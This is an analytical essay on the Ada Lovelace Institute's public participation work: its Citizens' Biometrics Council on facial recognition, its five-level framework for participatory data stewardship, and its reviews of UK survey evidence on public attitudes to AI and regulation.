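# The Ada Lovelace Institute's work on public participation in AI and data

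## What is the Ada Lovelace Institute, and how does it consult the public?

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a research institute in London that studies how data and artificial intelligence affect people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on social policy, set it up in early 2018 and named it after the nineteenth-century mathematician. The foundation committed £5 million over five years at the launch and remains the main funder. Its partners in setting up the institute included the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Wellcome Trust, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) and techUK (the trade association of British technology companies). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Our funders* also lists the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the Health Foundation and the philanthropic organisation Luminate as additional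 funders, but no technology companies.

The Ada Lovelace Institute has no legal powers. It publishes research, answers government consultations and tries to persuade ministers, regulators and companies. Much of this work rests on a claim in *Public Participation & Research*, an undated statement of the institute's aims, that uses of AI "can only be legitimate and trustworthy" if decision-makers take people's views and experiences into account and involve them in how decisions are made. The institute applies this above all to minority groups, who often gain least from the technology and bear the worst of its effects.

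That claim mixes two reasons for consulting people: they have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, and what they know makes those decisions better. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023) lists legitimacy, accountability and evidence as the benefits of public participation and ranks evidence as the most significant, which emphasises the second reason. A right to a say holds even where the public's contribution improves nothing, and a panel of 50 cannot exercise it for the millions who were not invited. The claim about better decisions is empirical and could be false. If an opinion poll or a committee of experts produced equally good rules for less money, that claim would give no reason to convene a panel.

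### Three ways of asking

The institute uses three kinds of method. The first is the representative survey, which puts fixed questions to a sample that resembles the population in order to estimate how the whole population would answer. In 2019 the institute surveyed about 4,000 UK adults on facial recognition and found that a small majority wanted the government to limit police use. But respondents can answer such questions without ever having thought about facial recognition. The percentages do not show why people answered as they did or what they would think after an afternoon studying the evidence, and the survey misses any concerns the researchers did not think to ask about.

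Public deliberation costs far more per person. Organisers bring together a small and varied group, give its members evidence and time, let them question specialists, and ask them for conclusions. This produces recommendations and many hours of transcript that record the reasons behind them. However, a show of hands among 50 people is not an estimate of national opinion, and by the end the members know much more than the general public. Their conclusions are evidence of what people might think if they had the same opportunity.

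In co-designed research, members of the public help to set the questions, gather the evidence and interpret it. The institute calls this peer research when they study their own community. The method can reveal experiences that an outside researcher would not know to ask about, or that people would not confide to a stranger. It cannot show how common those experiences are, and co-researchers may have a stake in what they find.

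### The Citizens' Biometrics Council

The institute's best-documented deliberation was about biometrics, the technologies that identify people by their faces, voices, fingerprints and other bodily characteristics. *The Citizens’ Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021) describes how the institute followed its 2019 survey with a panel that met between February and October 2020 to discuss the question "What is or isn't OK when it comes to the use of ..."

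Hopkins Van Mil, a public engagement firm, recruited members through a market research agency. It looked for 30 people around Bristol and 30 around Manchester, areas the institute picked partly to avoid a London bias. The agency selected for a spread of age, gender, ethnicity, disability, social background, working status, urban or rural home and attitudes to the use of data. Members were paid for each workshop.

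Alongside the main panel, the institute convened three smaller groups of seven to twelve people through charities and community organisations: one of people from ethnic minorities, one of disabled people and one of LGBTQI+ people. Their involvement was the part of the project closest to co-designed research. The groups met for about two hours beforehand to suggest what the Council should discuss, and again afterwards to comment on its findings. At least one person from each group also sat on the Council.

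The organisers planned three weekends of workshops in each city. When the first lockdown began in March 2020, Bristol had finished two weekends and Manchester one. The remaining workshops took place on Zoom that autumn, in sessions of up to two hours. Some members dropped out, the organisers recruited a few replacements, and 50 people completed the process. The institute says the deliberation lasted 60 hours in total. Since three weekends of six-hour days come to 36 hours at most, the institute probably added the two groups' hours together, in which case each member attended about half of the total.

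Fourteen speakers gave evidence. They included an officer of the Metropolitan Police, a campaigner from the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, staff from two companies that sell biometric systems, officials from the data protection regulator, and the former Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioners. Members also read news articles, academic research and company material, some of it in summaries written by the institute's staff and the facilitators.

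This gave the organisers considerable influence, and they were not neutral, since the institute had called for a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019. In *How to make a Citizens’ Biometrics Council* (2021), the institute's staff conceded that they could not produce neutral material, because any summary involves interpretation. They instead presented a range of openly partial views, let members question all of them, and had an outside oversight group check the balance. The Metropolitan Police officer who spoke to the Council also sat on that oversight group and reviewed the final report. Her involvement makes it harder to argue that the institute biased the evidence against the police, though it also gave an interested party three chances to influence the exercise.

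The transcripts contain arguments that a questionnaire would have missed. Members had worried a great deal about facial recognition systems that make more errors with Black and Asian faces. Some speakers then asked what members would think if the systems became completely accurate, and so more powerful tools of surveillance. Most members felt that this changed little, because they thought an accurate system needed safeguards too. When discussing consent, one member pointed to the cookie notices on websites: "If we can do it with cookies, we can do it with faces." Others replied that a right to opt out means little if people who refuse have to wait in a longer queue, and that in policing, offenders would be the first to opt out.

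In the final workshop, members wrote 30 recommendations in several small groups. Nobody asked the whole Council to agree on a list, and Peppin describes the result as a range of conclusions without consensus. Several recommendations were for an independent body to oversee biometrics. In one, this body would license uses of the technology and "have some teeth", with the Financial Conduct Authority as the model. Another was for a Biometrics Act with prison among its penalties. Under others, the private sector would need opt-in consent, gyms and banks would have to destroy the data of customers who leave, and there would be no large-scale rollout before legislation was in place.

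The list is inconsistent. One group would accept 99% accuracy for police systems and 95% elsewhere, while another demanded 100%. The members recorded "mixed views" on crime prevention.

The institute then sorted the recommendations under three headings: new legislation, an independent oversight authority and minimum standards. It also made its own argument that a new regulator might only add to the confusion, and that giving an existing office more power would be more pragmatic. Policymakers who read only the report's conclusion would therefore see a milder proposal than some members had written.

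### What became of the recommendations

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, gave the clearest response. It considered the Council's recommendations while drafting guidance on biometric data, and in November 2022 it and the institute recalled some of the members to examine the ICO's proposals. Thirty-two people volunteered within two days, and 30 took part in three online evening sessions totalling just over five hours.

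Participants found the draft reassuring on fairness, consent and transparency, but doubted that the ICO could enforce it. Some asked whether a fine of several million pounds would be more than a business cost to a company worth billions. Twenty-five of 29 said binding rules mattered more than advisory guidance when asked to choose between them. The majority was large, but people who return after two years are probably the keenest members, so the proportion is a poor guide to the views of even the original 50.

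The ICO said that the sessions had "helped us in framing what the law expects organisations to do". This is the strongest evidence that the sessions influenced the regulator, but it does not identify a passage that the members changed. The ICO also could not give most of the members what they wanted, because it cannot make law. In its *Biometric recognition guidance impact assessment* (2024), every option apart from doing nothing was some form of guidance.

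The Ada Lovelace Institute also says that evidence from the Council helped to "inform and influence" the UK's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill and the EU's AI Act, but it does not name any clause in either that changed as a result. The UK bill lapsed in May 2024, when the government called a general election before Parliament had passed it. The bill would have abolished the post of Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, which the institute had hoped to see strengthened, and moved some of its functions to another commissioner. In 2022, an official discussing this change with the BFEG, an advisory group on the ethics of biometrics and forensics, could not say whether the receiving office would get extra resources. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the bill, left the post unchanged.

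The AI Act passed, and it restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places. But the European Commission's draft, published in April 2021, about three weeks after the Council's report, already contained a version of those restrictions, so any influence must have come during the later amendments. The institute does not say where.

British law on facial recognition has changed little since the Council met. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, and found "fundamental deficiencies" in the legal framework. The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) cites the same judgment to support its position that the police have a legal basis for using it. Both readings are fair, because the court accepted that the police had the power but objected that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

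The government proposed a new framework for law enforcement use of biometrics in December 2025, and in July 2026 a House of Lords committee was asking the Home Secretary why it was taking so long. On 4 November 2026, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), ministers promised a statute covering the police and other public bodies, and a new independent body to take over and extend the existing oversight roles. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that body could seek a court injunction to stop a police force from using facial recognition. It also promises independent testing for bias and a separate code for private businesses. These plans are not yet law. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026),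 dated 17 November, William Webster welcomed them but was still waiting for the Police Reform Bill to reach Parliament, and he asked whether the new body would have adequate resources. The Scottish government intends to settle the legal position before police deployments begin, as Computer Weekly reported in *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

A single independent body with power to stop misuse is close to what the Council asked for, but there is little evidence that the Council influenced the plan. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) welcomes three outside reports, and the Council's is not among them. Two came from the institute: a legal review by the barrister Matthew Ryder, which it commissioned to run in parallel with the Council, and its own 2025 policy report. Several regulators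 had also called the law inadequate before the Council published anything, and the government's own stated reason for acting is that police lack the confidence to use facial recognition "at significantly greater scale". The Council may have contributed indirectly by strengthening the institute's case, but no public document shows that the plan would look different without it.

The members' recommendation against a large-scale rollout before legislation plainly failed. Ten police forces in England and Wales had used live facial recognition by December 2025. By July 2026 around 18 were using it in some form, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. The government has since paid to triple the number of camera vans.

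### The case against deliberation, and the replies

Defenders of deliberation accept that a panel of fifty people cannot be statistically representative of a country. Peppin writes "nor should they aim to be", because the purpose of such panels is to reflect the diversity of views in a population and find out the reasons behind them. Surveys can measure how common each view is. The Council offers modest support for this position. Its Bristol and Manchester groups met separately, and the organisers noticed no notable differences in the themes they raised, so the results did not depend entirely on who took part. However, both groups had the same organisers and programme.

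A varied membership does not guarantee that every view is heard, either. LGBTQI+ participants said the discussion focused more on racial injustice than on prejudice against gay and transgender people. The reply also works only if the panel's purpose is to supply evidence. If the public has a right to a say, consulting 50 recruits who have no mandate from anyone else does not satisfy that right.

The institute argues that most people can handle a technical subject if they have time, support and a reason to bother, though some critics doubt this. The exchanges on accuracy and consent support the institute's view. But there are limits to what participants learn. At the recall, one member believed that companies could lawfully deploy a biased system and correct it later, and the institute had to add a note explaining that they cannot.

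Deliberation is also expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that it is "time and resource-intensive", and says that a council of this size was the most it could afford. Planning began in September 2019 and the report appeared 18 months later, including a delay of about six months caused by the pandemic. Recalling the same members may partly reduce the expense, since much of the cost goes on teaching participants about the subject. Hopkins Van Mil had set aside time in 2022 to reacquaint members with it and found that they did not need it. Payments to the 30 participants, at £130 each, came to £3,900, although facilitators and staff cost extra. The firm runs such events commercially, so it is not a disinterested judge of their value, but a standing panel that a regulator can consult again is clearly cheaper than a new one each time.

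Defenders have less to say about a panel whose organiser cannot act on the results. A public authority that sets up a panel has often agreed in advance to listen and respond. The institute could only promise members that it would press their conclusions on the people with power. By August 2021 it was measuring its progress by its conversations with more than 20 organisations and journalists and by mentions in the *Financial Times*, *Politico* and *Nature*, which are signs of attention. When members asked for public involvement to continue, the institute replied that those who develop, deploy and govern the technology were responsible for starting it.

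## How much power can people be given over the use of data?

The members of the Citizens' Biometrics Council could only advise. In September 2021, six months after the Council's report, the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Participatory data stewardship*, a guide for organisations that hold data and could offer people more than an advisory role. Lead author Reema Patel and her colleagues drew on more than 100 case studies and sorted the ways of involving the public into five levels by how much power each gives people.

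### From a ladder to five levels

The idea of ranking participation by power comes from Sherry Arnstein, an American policymaker. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) used examples from three US federal programmes on urban renewal and poverty to build a scale of eight rungs, which she "designed to be provocative". The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials stage participation to "educate" or "cure" participants. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called degrees of tokenism because people may speak and be heard but cannot make anyone act on what they say. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Arnstein wrote that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" that lets officials claim to have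 considered every side.

The International Association for Public Participation, a professional body, has a gentler scale of five steps: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. Each step includes a promise to the public, and the promise for "empower", the top step, is "We will implement what you decide." The institute combined this scale with Arnstein's ladder and applied the result to data.

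The institute's five-level version has no equivalent of manipulation or therapy, so it assumes the organiser acts in good faith. Its labels are also kinder than Arnstein's. The institute describes "involve" in the terms she used for placation, in which citizens advise but the people in power keep the right to decide. By her standard, the lowest three levels are all tokenism, and so is the Citizens' Biometrics Council, which the institute lists under "involve".

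The data steward, the organisation that holds and uses data on behalf of others, makes these promises. The institute expects stewards to put those people's interests ahead of their own. It calls the people "beneficiaries", a term that covers anyone affected by a use of data, even if the data is not about them. Beneficiaries include workers whose employer manages them by algorithm and migrants who are missing from a dataset that officials use to plan services. The word is odd for people whom the data may harm, and by 2024 the institute preferred the separate terms "data subjects" and "affected people".

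To decide whom to involve, a steward should ask who has a stake in the outcome, who is most likely to benefit or be harmed directly, and who is likely to be over-represented or under-represented in the data. The last question matters because a steward who contacts only the people in a dataset won't hear from those it leaves out.

### Inform and consult

At the lowest level, the steward promises to tell people how it uses their data. The institute's example is the algorithm registers that Helsinki and Amsterdam launched in 2020, which are public lists of the automated systems each city uses, with simple explanations for casual readers and more detail for specialists. The Finnish company Saidot runs them. In principle, a resident could use a register to do an "armchair audit" of a system that affects them, but the institute doubts whether non-specialists can do this. It also cites critics who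 warn that transparency can create an illusion of control.

Both registers were still in use in 2024, according to *Participatory and inclusive data stewardship* (Field Reid and Modhvadia, 2024), the institute's later review of the field. This suggests that the cities think them worth keeping, but it does not show that any resident has used one to get a system changed.

A steward who consults people promises to listen, acknowledge their concerns and report back on what difference they made. The institute's example is CityVerve, a two-year, government-funded trial in Manchester that placed sensors around the city and combined data on health, transport and the environment. Its organisers attracted 1,000 people to workshops and reached another 11,300 through art and performance. These are attendance figures, and the institute does not identify any decision about the sensors or the data that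 the public changed. The trial ended before the institute published its framework. The institute does admit that organisers often fail to connect what people tell them to what they do next, in which case the consultation lends legitimacy to a decision they would have made anyway.

The institute replies to Arnstein that English courts have since adopted four principles for telling a fair consultation from a sham one, which the barrister Stephen Sedley put forward in the Gunning case. (The institute dates the case to 1989, but the Consultation Institute, a British body that advises on consultations, correctly gives 1985.) A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage. It must give people enough information to consider the proposals intelligently, and adequate time to respond. It must also conscientiously take the responses into account before it decides.

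The Supreme Court endorsed these principles in 2014, in a case against the London borough of Haringey. The council had consulted residents on cutting council tax relief by between 18% and 22%, without mentioning any alternative. The judges unanimously declared the consultation unlawful but declined to order a new one because that would be disproportionate, according to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014).

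Arnstein accepted that consultation could be a legitimate step towards fuller participation, but she called it a sham on its own because nothing guarantees that officials will consider what people tell them. The Gunning principles go some way towards such a guarantee, so the institute is right that consultation need not be a sham. But the principles do not resolve her complaint about power, because a council can follow all four, read every response, disagree with all of them and still go ahead. Even the residents who won in the Supreme Court got a declaration but no second consultation.

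A defender of consultation could reply that it has value even when it doesn't transfer power. Monckton Chambers' *R Moseley v LB Haringey* (2014) summarises the three purposes the judges gave for it: to improve decisions, to avoid the sense of injustice people feel when nobody asks them, and to reflect a democratic principle. The first two are good reasons to consult people, but they would not have satisfied Arnstein, and only the third comes close to her concern.

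The defence is weakest for data held by companies, which hold much of it. The Gunning principles bind public bodies, but a company has no such duty to the customers whose data it holds. Data protection law requires organisations to seek people's views, "where appropriate", when they assess the risks of new technology. But Field Reid and Modhvadia write that this rarely happens, and an organisation that does ask has no obligation to report back.

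### Involve, collaborate and empower

A steward that involves people promises that its decisions will directly reflect their concerns, but it still makes the decisions itself. The institute's example is the Danish Board of Technology, which from 1986 had a statutory duty to inform citizens and politicians about new technologies. At its "consensus conferences", groups of non-specialists learned about a technology from experts and then wrote a report, which went to the Danish Parliament and the press. The groups that considered food irradiation and genetic modification each recommended that the government not fund the technology, and Parliament endorsed both recommendations.

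This is the clearest example in the framework of politicians following the public's advice. The board had a formal route to legislators, which the Citizens' Biometrics Council lacked. However, neither of those technologies was a use of data. A body that depends on a statute can also be abolished by law, as the board was in Denmark in 2011, when public funding was shrinking. A non-profit foundation took over its work without the statutory role. The institute itself cautions that deliberation is costly and excludes people who cannot spare the time.

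Collaboration means that people negotiate with the steward over trade-offs, and the steward promises to adopt their advice "to the maximum extent possible". The institute's example is UK Biobank, a medical database built on blood, urine and saliva samples from 500,000 volunteers, whose health it has tracked for years. The main weakness is that the volunteers select themselves. Minority groups are under-represented in biobanks generally, so research that relies on biobanks may miss effects specific to those groups. Donors may also be unsure exactly how researchers have used their data.

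At the top level, people make the decisions and the steward provides advice and help when they ask for it. Salus, a non-profit cooperative that members of the public founded in Barcelona in 2017, collects health data from its members for research, including everyday measures such as step counts. Together they wrote a licence with five conditions:

- Researchers may use the data only for research on health.
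- Only bodies such as public institutions, universities and foundations may run the projects, and not for commercial purposes.
- The results must be available to everyone at no cost.
- All data must be anonymous before anyone uses it.
- Donors can end researchers' access to their data, or alter its terms, whenever they wish.

The institute acknowledges that cooperatives demand a lot from members, and so tend to exclude people who are short of time, money or knowledge of the rules. Cooperatives also struggle to raise funds, because they cannot offer shares to outside investors.

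### Who decides: UK Biobank and Salus

Suppose a drug company wants health data to study diabetes. It can apply to UK Biobank, which is open to industry and academic researchers and charges a subscription for access. UK Biobank decides whether to approve the application, on terms it has set. The volunteers agreed to health research when they joined, and do not vote on individual projects. A volunteer who objects to the company can leave at any time without giving a reason. UK Biobank would then stop supplying that person's data to researchers and destroy the samples, although it might not be able to trace every remnant it had already distributed.

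Salus would have to refuse the company because its licence prohibits commercial research. A university could run the same study if it accepted the members' terms, including free publication of the results.

UK Biobank's volunteers can therefore leave, but they cannot also write the rules, as the members of Salus can. This makes UK Biobank a poor example of collaboration as the institute defines it. Its donors can accept or decline the terms they are offered but cannot negotiate them, and the audits that the institute mentions protect donors without giving them a say.

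Giving members more control does not necessarily make Salus better for them. A donor with diabetes might want drug companies to have the data, because they turn research into treatments. Control over a database also does members little good if researchers do not use it. UK Biobank's volunteers contributed to research on COVID-19, and 20,000 of them gave further blood samples for it. The institute does not say how many members Salus has or name any study that has used its data.

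Salus also does not empower everyone the institute calls a beneficiary. A cooperative gives power to the people who supply the data, but medical research also affects patients who never joined, and they have no vote.

UK Biobank was still one of the leading examples of pooled health data in the institute's 2024 review. Cooperatives have had a harder time. Driver's Seat, an American cooperative founded in 2019, helped taxi and delivery drivers collect and analyse data about their own pay and working time. Drivers downloaded its app 20,000 times and used the data to campaign for better conditions, but it never found a profitable business model and had to close. Members had real control over the organisation, including a vote on the plans for closing it. In 2024 its tools passed to a research project at Princeton University.

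### Does participation produce trust and fairness?

The Ada Lovelace Institute claims its report "provides evidence" that involving people can make the use of data fairer, rebalance power and raise public confidence. It draws this as a loop, in which participation leads to more representative uses of data, fairer outcomes and greater trust, which encourage more people to take part.

The case studies cannot establish whether having a say makes people more trusting. They describe how each project worked and what its organisers intended, but seldom what happened afterwards. None of the five main cases includes a measure of trust before and after, or a comparison with a similar project that did not involve the public. The institute cites a University of Bristol study of why people donate data, which found that the wish to serve society was the strongest predictor. That finding is useful for recruiting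 donors, but it does not show whether having a say increases trust.

One of the institute's own examples is evidence against these benefits. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a high-tech district on Toronto's waterfront and proposed a "civic data trust" to oversee the data. The proposal failed to reassure the public, and the company abandoned the project. The institute explains this by saying that the public agency involved should have asked residents what they wanted before it entered the partnership. That may well be right, but the institute claims these benefits only for "effective" participation. If every exercise that fails to win trust counts as ineffective, no case could refute the claim.

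The institute has the highest hopes for building deliberation into the running of data-sharing partnerships, but this is also where it has the least evidence. It found no successful pilot among more than 100 cases. Instead, it describes a project by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, to design a mental health databank with people aged 17 to 24 in India, South Africa and the UK. That project was at an early stage, and the institute said its impact remained to be seen.

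The framework also implies that more power is better. The institute says there is no single right way to involve people, yet it describes empowerment as the "end goal". A group made up largely of data scientists and students discussed the framework in 2022 and disagreed that more power is better, according to Day's summary, *Participatory Data Stewardship*. People with a serious illness may be glad to contribute to research but have no wish to manage a database. Day also writes that a project can get bogged down if its participants have to run it. The group found little practical advice on choosing a level.

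A high level of participation can make a project less representative. If only people with free time and confidence join a cooperative, its decisions will reflect their interests. A well-run consultation might reach a wider range of people, though they would have no way to enforce their views. The levels measure how much power participants have, but a steward also needs to know who the participants are. An organisation that people already trust may sometimes represent them better than an elected board of volunteers, but it would rank lower in the framework because members would have less direct control.

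### The reviews of 2024 and 2025

The institute came to accept much of this criticism. For the 2024 review, Field Reid and Modhvadia searched for work on participatory data stewardship published or still active since 2018. They narrowed 2,037 results to 262 projects and pieces of literature, and interviewed ten specialists. Half of the organisations they found were academic, and a quarter of the entries concerned health data. More than two-thirds of the organisations were in North America, the UK or elsewhere in Europe, partly because they searched in English from a British browser.

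They then sorted the entries by the five levels. Collaboration accounted for 27% and empowerment for 23%, compared with 16% for consultation, 14% for involvement and 11% for informing. The remaining 9% were unclear. The search terms included "data trusts" and "data cooperatives", which are arrangements for sharing control, and much of what the search found was theory. Only 28% of the entries on data trusts, in which trustees manage data rights on behalf of others, described a project that anyone had put into practice. The results therefore don't show that half of all participation in data gives people substantial power.

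The sorting also exposed a flaw in the framework. The researchers often could not tell collaboration from empowerment, because published information seldom showed who had the final say. Some of the projects they classed as collaborative let donors adjust their consent over time and take part in governance, while others took people's data and gave them little control. The researchers concluded that the relationship between participation and power is not linear, and that the 2021 framework needed revision.

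The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory and inclusive data stewardship*, an undated page announcing the project, lists the effectiveness of different methods among the questions for the review. By the time the review was published, Field Reid and Modhvadia had ruled that question out of scope and left it to later research. They wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to judge whether the hopes for participatory stewardship were realistic. Their interviewees thought most projects struggled to grow beyond a pilot, mainly for lack of money. One also worried about participation washing, meaning public involvement staged for appearance's sake, because each bad exercise makes people less willing to join the next.

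A more selective academic review, *Facing the ambiguities of participation in data-driven projects* (Fassbender, Kuehnlein and Henderson, 2025), screened 1,642 items and kept 27 cases, all real projects described in peer-reviewed papers. Many of its search terms came from the institute's 2021 report, but none of that report's five main cases is among the 27. Its search dates from September 2022, so it covers nothing newer.

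Its most useful idea is the distinction between giving a project labour or resources, such as counting birds or donating medical records, and helping to make its rules, for example by drafting a policy on who may see the data. Outsiders helped to supply the data in 21 of the 27 cases, but they helped to plan how the project would handle it in only five. The distinction also applies to UK Biobank, whose volunteers contribute a great deal but have very little say in decisions.

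Fassbender and colleagues also found reasons to limit participants' power. The organisers of a database on hazardous chemicals in building materials restricted outsiders' role in governance to keep lobbyists from influencing it. The team behind a project to map pavements for pedestrians planned to hand over control gradually, so that the map would keep working during the handover. The reviewers concluded that giving participants more say over the rules does not necessarily serve the collective interest.

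In a few of the 27 cases, participation clearly shaped the rules. Researchers on a tuberculosis project agreed a binding data policy with Indigenous representatives. Patients helped draft a British health data centre's procedure for sharing records, and members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, decide on requests to use their data. These results are firmer than attendance figures because each concerns who may use the data and how. But the reviewers had to rely on other researchers' descriptions and could not assess whether any of the projects succeeded, so the institute's claims about trust and fairness remain untested.

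## What do the public think about AI, and how good is the evidence?

Policymakers who want to know what people think about AI usually turn to existing research rather than wait for a citizens' jury. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), by Anna Colom, Roshni Modhvadia and Octavia Reeve, gathered that research for them. It came out that October, shortly before the AI Safety Summit, a meeting at Bletchley Park to which the British government invited other governments, leading AI companies and researchers.

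"What do the public think about AI?" is a rapid review, which gives up completeness for speed. Researchers searched online by keyword, added studies they received through professional contacts, and sorted the results by theme. The review covers 14 representative surveys, nine deliberations, six interview or focus-group studies and one piece of peer research. Most of this work is British and dates from 2018 or later.

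### What the review found

People judge each use of AI separately. Many of the figures behind this finding come from the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), a survey of 4,010 adults in Great Britain. Its results are now dated, because OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the fieldwork began in November 2022. The survey covered 17 uses of AI, and each respondent rated nine of them on how beneficial they were and, separately, how concerning, so the same person could call a use both beneficial and concerning.

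Most people saw a benefit in 11 of the 17 uses. Nine in ten saw a benefit in software that detects the risk of cancer from a scan, though 56% feared it would lead to too much reliance on the technology and too little on professional judgement. Driverless cars concerned 72% of people and autonomous weapons 71%.

That fear appears throughout most of the review. In the 2022 survey, 64% thought employers would rely too heavily on AI when recruiting. The qualitative studies help explain why. Workshop participants in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US doubted that a machine could weigh extenuating circumstances or decide to give somebody a chance. An American in another study thought it unfair that an algorithm could undo everything a person had worked and planned for.

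People also want rules for AI. When the 2022 survey asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62% chose laws and regulation and 59% chose a procedure for appealing to a human. To keep AI safe, 41% chose an independent regulator, the most popular option, although 18- to 24-year-olds preferred to make the companies responsible. Panels such as the Citizens' Biometrics Council also said that a regulator needs the power to punish.

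The review also concludes that people want a say. Participants in an NHS discussion of health data asked for their views to count as much as those of other interested parties. Jurors the institute convened to discuss the use of data in pandemics wanted members of the public on regulatory bodies. Children aged seven to 11 in Scotland wanted developers to consult them about AI systems built with their data.

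### How opinion has moved since 2022

The two institutes ran a second survey in October and November 2024, this time of 3,513 people across the whole UK. It covered eight uses of AI, six of them from the first survey. People saw about as much benefit in those six as before but were more worried about them, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, published in March 2025. Concern about using AI to assess welfare claims rose from 44% to 59%, and concern about robotic care assistants from 48% to 58%. In 2022, perceived benefits outweighed concerns for every repeated use except driverless cars. By 2024, they did so for only three: cancer detection, police facial recognition and predicting whether borrowers will repay a loan.

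The institute reports that concern rose for all six uses, but *How does public feel about artificial intelligence*, a summary by NatCen, the research organisation that ran the fieldwork, excludes driverless cars from the rise. The disagreement is minor, since concern about driverless cars went from 72% to 75%.

A bigger problem is that the two surveys may not be comparable, because they used different panels of respondents and the first left out Northern Ireland. The institute calls the comparisons indicative. Still, some of the growth in concern is probably real. If the new panel had simply been readier to give strong answers, its ratings of benefit should have risen too, but they did not, apart from a slight increase for police facial recognition.

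It is less clear what people were concerned about. Only 18% had heard of AI being used to assess welfare claims, so most of the 59% who were worried were reacting to a description they had just read. Officials could still expect a similar reaction if they publicised such a system, but the result is weak evidence of a settled opinion and doesn't show how these systems treat claimants.

The second survey did more to reach people surveys usually miss. The first had only 90 Black respondents, too few for reliable estimates. For the second, the institute compared nine survey providers and set a target of 380 Black respondents, but the panel it chose had only 353 Black members. It invited all of them and 198 replied. It also recruited extra Asian respondents, people on low incomes and people with few digital skills, then weighted the results to match the population.

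This effort revealed differences between ethnic groups that the national average hides. Police use of facial recognition concerned 39% of the public, but 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. The survey had 198 Black respondents, so the margin of error for their figure is about seven percentage points, much smaller than the 18-point gap between them and the public as a whole. Yet 91% of the public also called the technology beneficial, so both its supporters and its critics could quote the survey accurately.

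For most uses of AI, people on low incomes were less likely to think the benefits outweighed the concerns, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, ethnicity and digital skills. The survey did not include a question about their reasons.

Views of AI also differ along political lines. In *Artificial intelligence*, a July 2025 chapter of the long-running British Social Attitudes series, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues compared people's views of AI with their positions on two scales, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Opinions differed considerably on government use of AI for surveillance and welfare decisions, according to NatCen's *Political attitudes shape public perceptions of artificial intelligence* (2025). NatCen describes attitudes as "strongly influenced" by political values, although a survey of this kind can show only a correlation. The 2023 review had looked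 at age, education and ethnicity. If politics also divides people, a government cannot settle an argument about welfare algorithms by appealing to what "the public" want.

### The 89% who want regulation

Public support for regulating AI has become very high. The share of people who said laws would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72% between the two surveys. In late 2025 the institute polled another 1,928 UK adults on regulation alone. The result that received most attention was 89%, which CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* describes as support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers.

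In *Great (public) expectations* (2025), Imogen Parker, the institute's associate director, reports that 89% of respondents said it was important that AI is regulated independently. On two separate questions, 89% wanted the government or regulators to be able to halt the use of harmful tools, and 89% agreed that companies should not release AI products "until they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down".

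These answers show that very few people oppose regulation. They are much weaker evidence of how highly people value it, because respondents could call independent oversight important without giving anything up. The third question does mention a drawback, but only delay, and few people would agree to the release of something unsafe. When the 2024 survey asked who should be responsible for safety, 58% chose an independent regulator and the same share chose the companies. The 89% comes from a different question, so the 41%, 58% and 89% do not show a surge in demand for a regulator.

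Parker also overstates one result. She writes that "sovereignty matters" to the public because less than a quarter disagreed that the government should favour British AI companies even if that meant using less powerful products. But many of the others may have had no opinion. Her better evidence is that only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if this meant lighter rules.

Research from outside the institute supports the same general picture. *UK Compass*, by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, found that the public was worried about AI and keen to see it controlled, based on a YouGov survey of 2,911 UK adults in December 2025.

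### How well does the review hold up?

The review reports assessing each study against criteria that gave confidence in its quality. It does not list the criteria or say how many studies failed them, so nobody else can repeat the selection or check whether it left out awkward results. The institute's 2024 review of data stewardship did report how many items it found and how many it kept.

Much of the evidence is also the institute's own. The review cites four sources for the statement that the public demand regulation of data and AI, and the institute produced three of them: an earlier evidence review, the pandemic juries and the Citizens' Biometrics Council. However, *What does the public think about AI*, a synthesis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a separate research organisation, also reports general support for regulation and careful management of AI. People seem to be less sure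 about who should enforce the rules, since a 2019 government survey found only 33% in favour of an independent regulator and 22% in favour of a government one.

The evidence that people want a say is weaker. It comes largely from deliberations and similar projects, whose participants had already agreed to spend hours or days discussing policy and so were the people most likely to want more of it. In the 2024 survey, half of respondents felt that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, while 27% felt that they did. But when asked who should keep AI safe, only about three in ten people in England, Scotland and Wales chose an oversight committee with citizen involvement. In Northern Ireland 48% did, though the sample was only 156 people. Many people evidently feel ignored but don't think that including citizens in oversight is the remedy.

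The review's warning against treating concern as ignorance is better supported. In 2022, graduates who felt well informed about technology were less likely than others to see benefits in facial recognition or targeted advertising. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, the science policy professor Jack Stilgoe also rejects the assumption that the people most familiar with a technology like it most. But in the 2024 survey, people who had already heard of a use were more likely to think its benefits outweighed their concerns, except for police facial recognition and chatbots such as ChatGPT. GovAI also finds that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic. These studies need not conflict, because having a degree, having heard of a product and understanding how it works are different things. Together they give no reason to expect a public information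 campaign to remove people's concerns.

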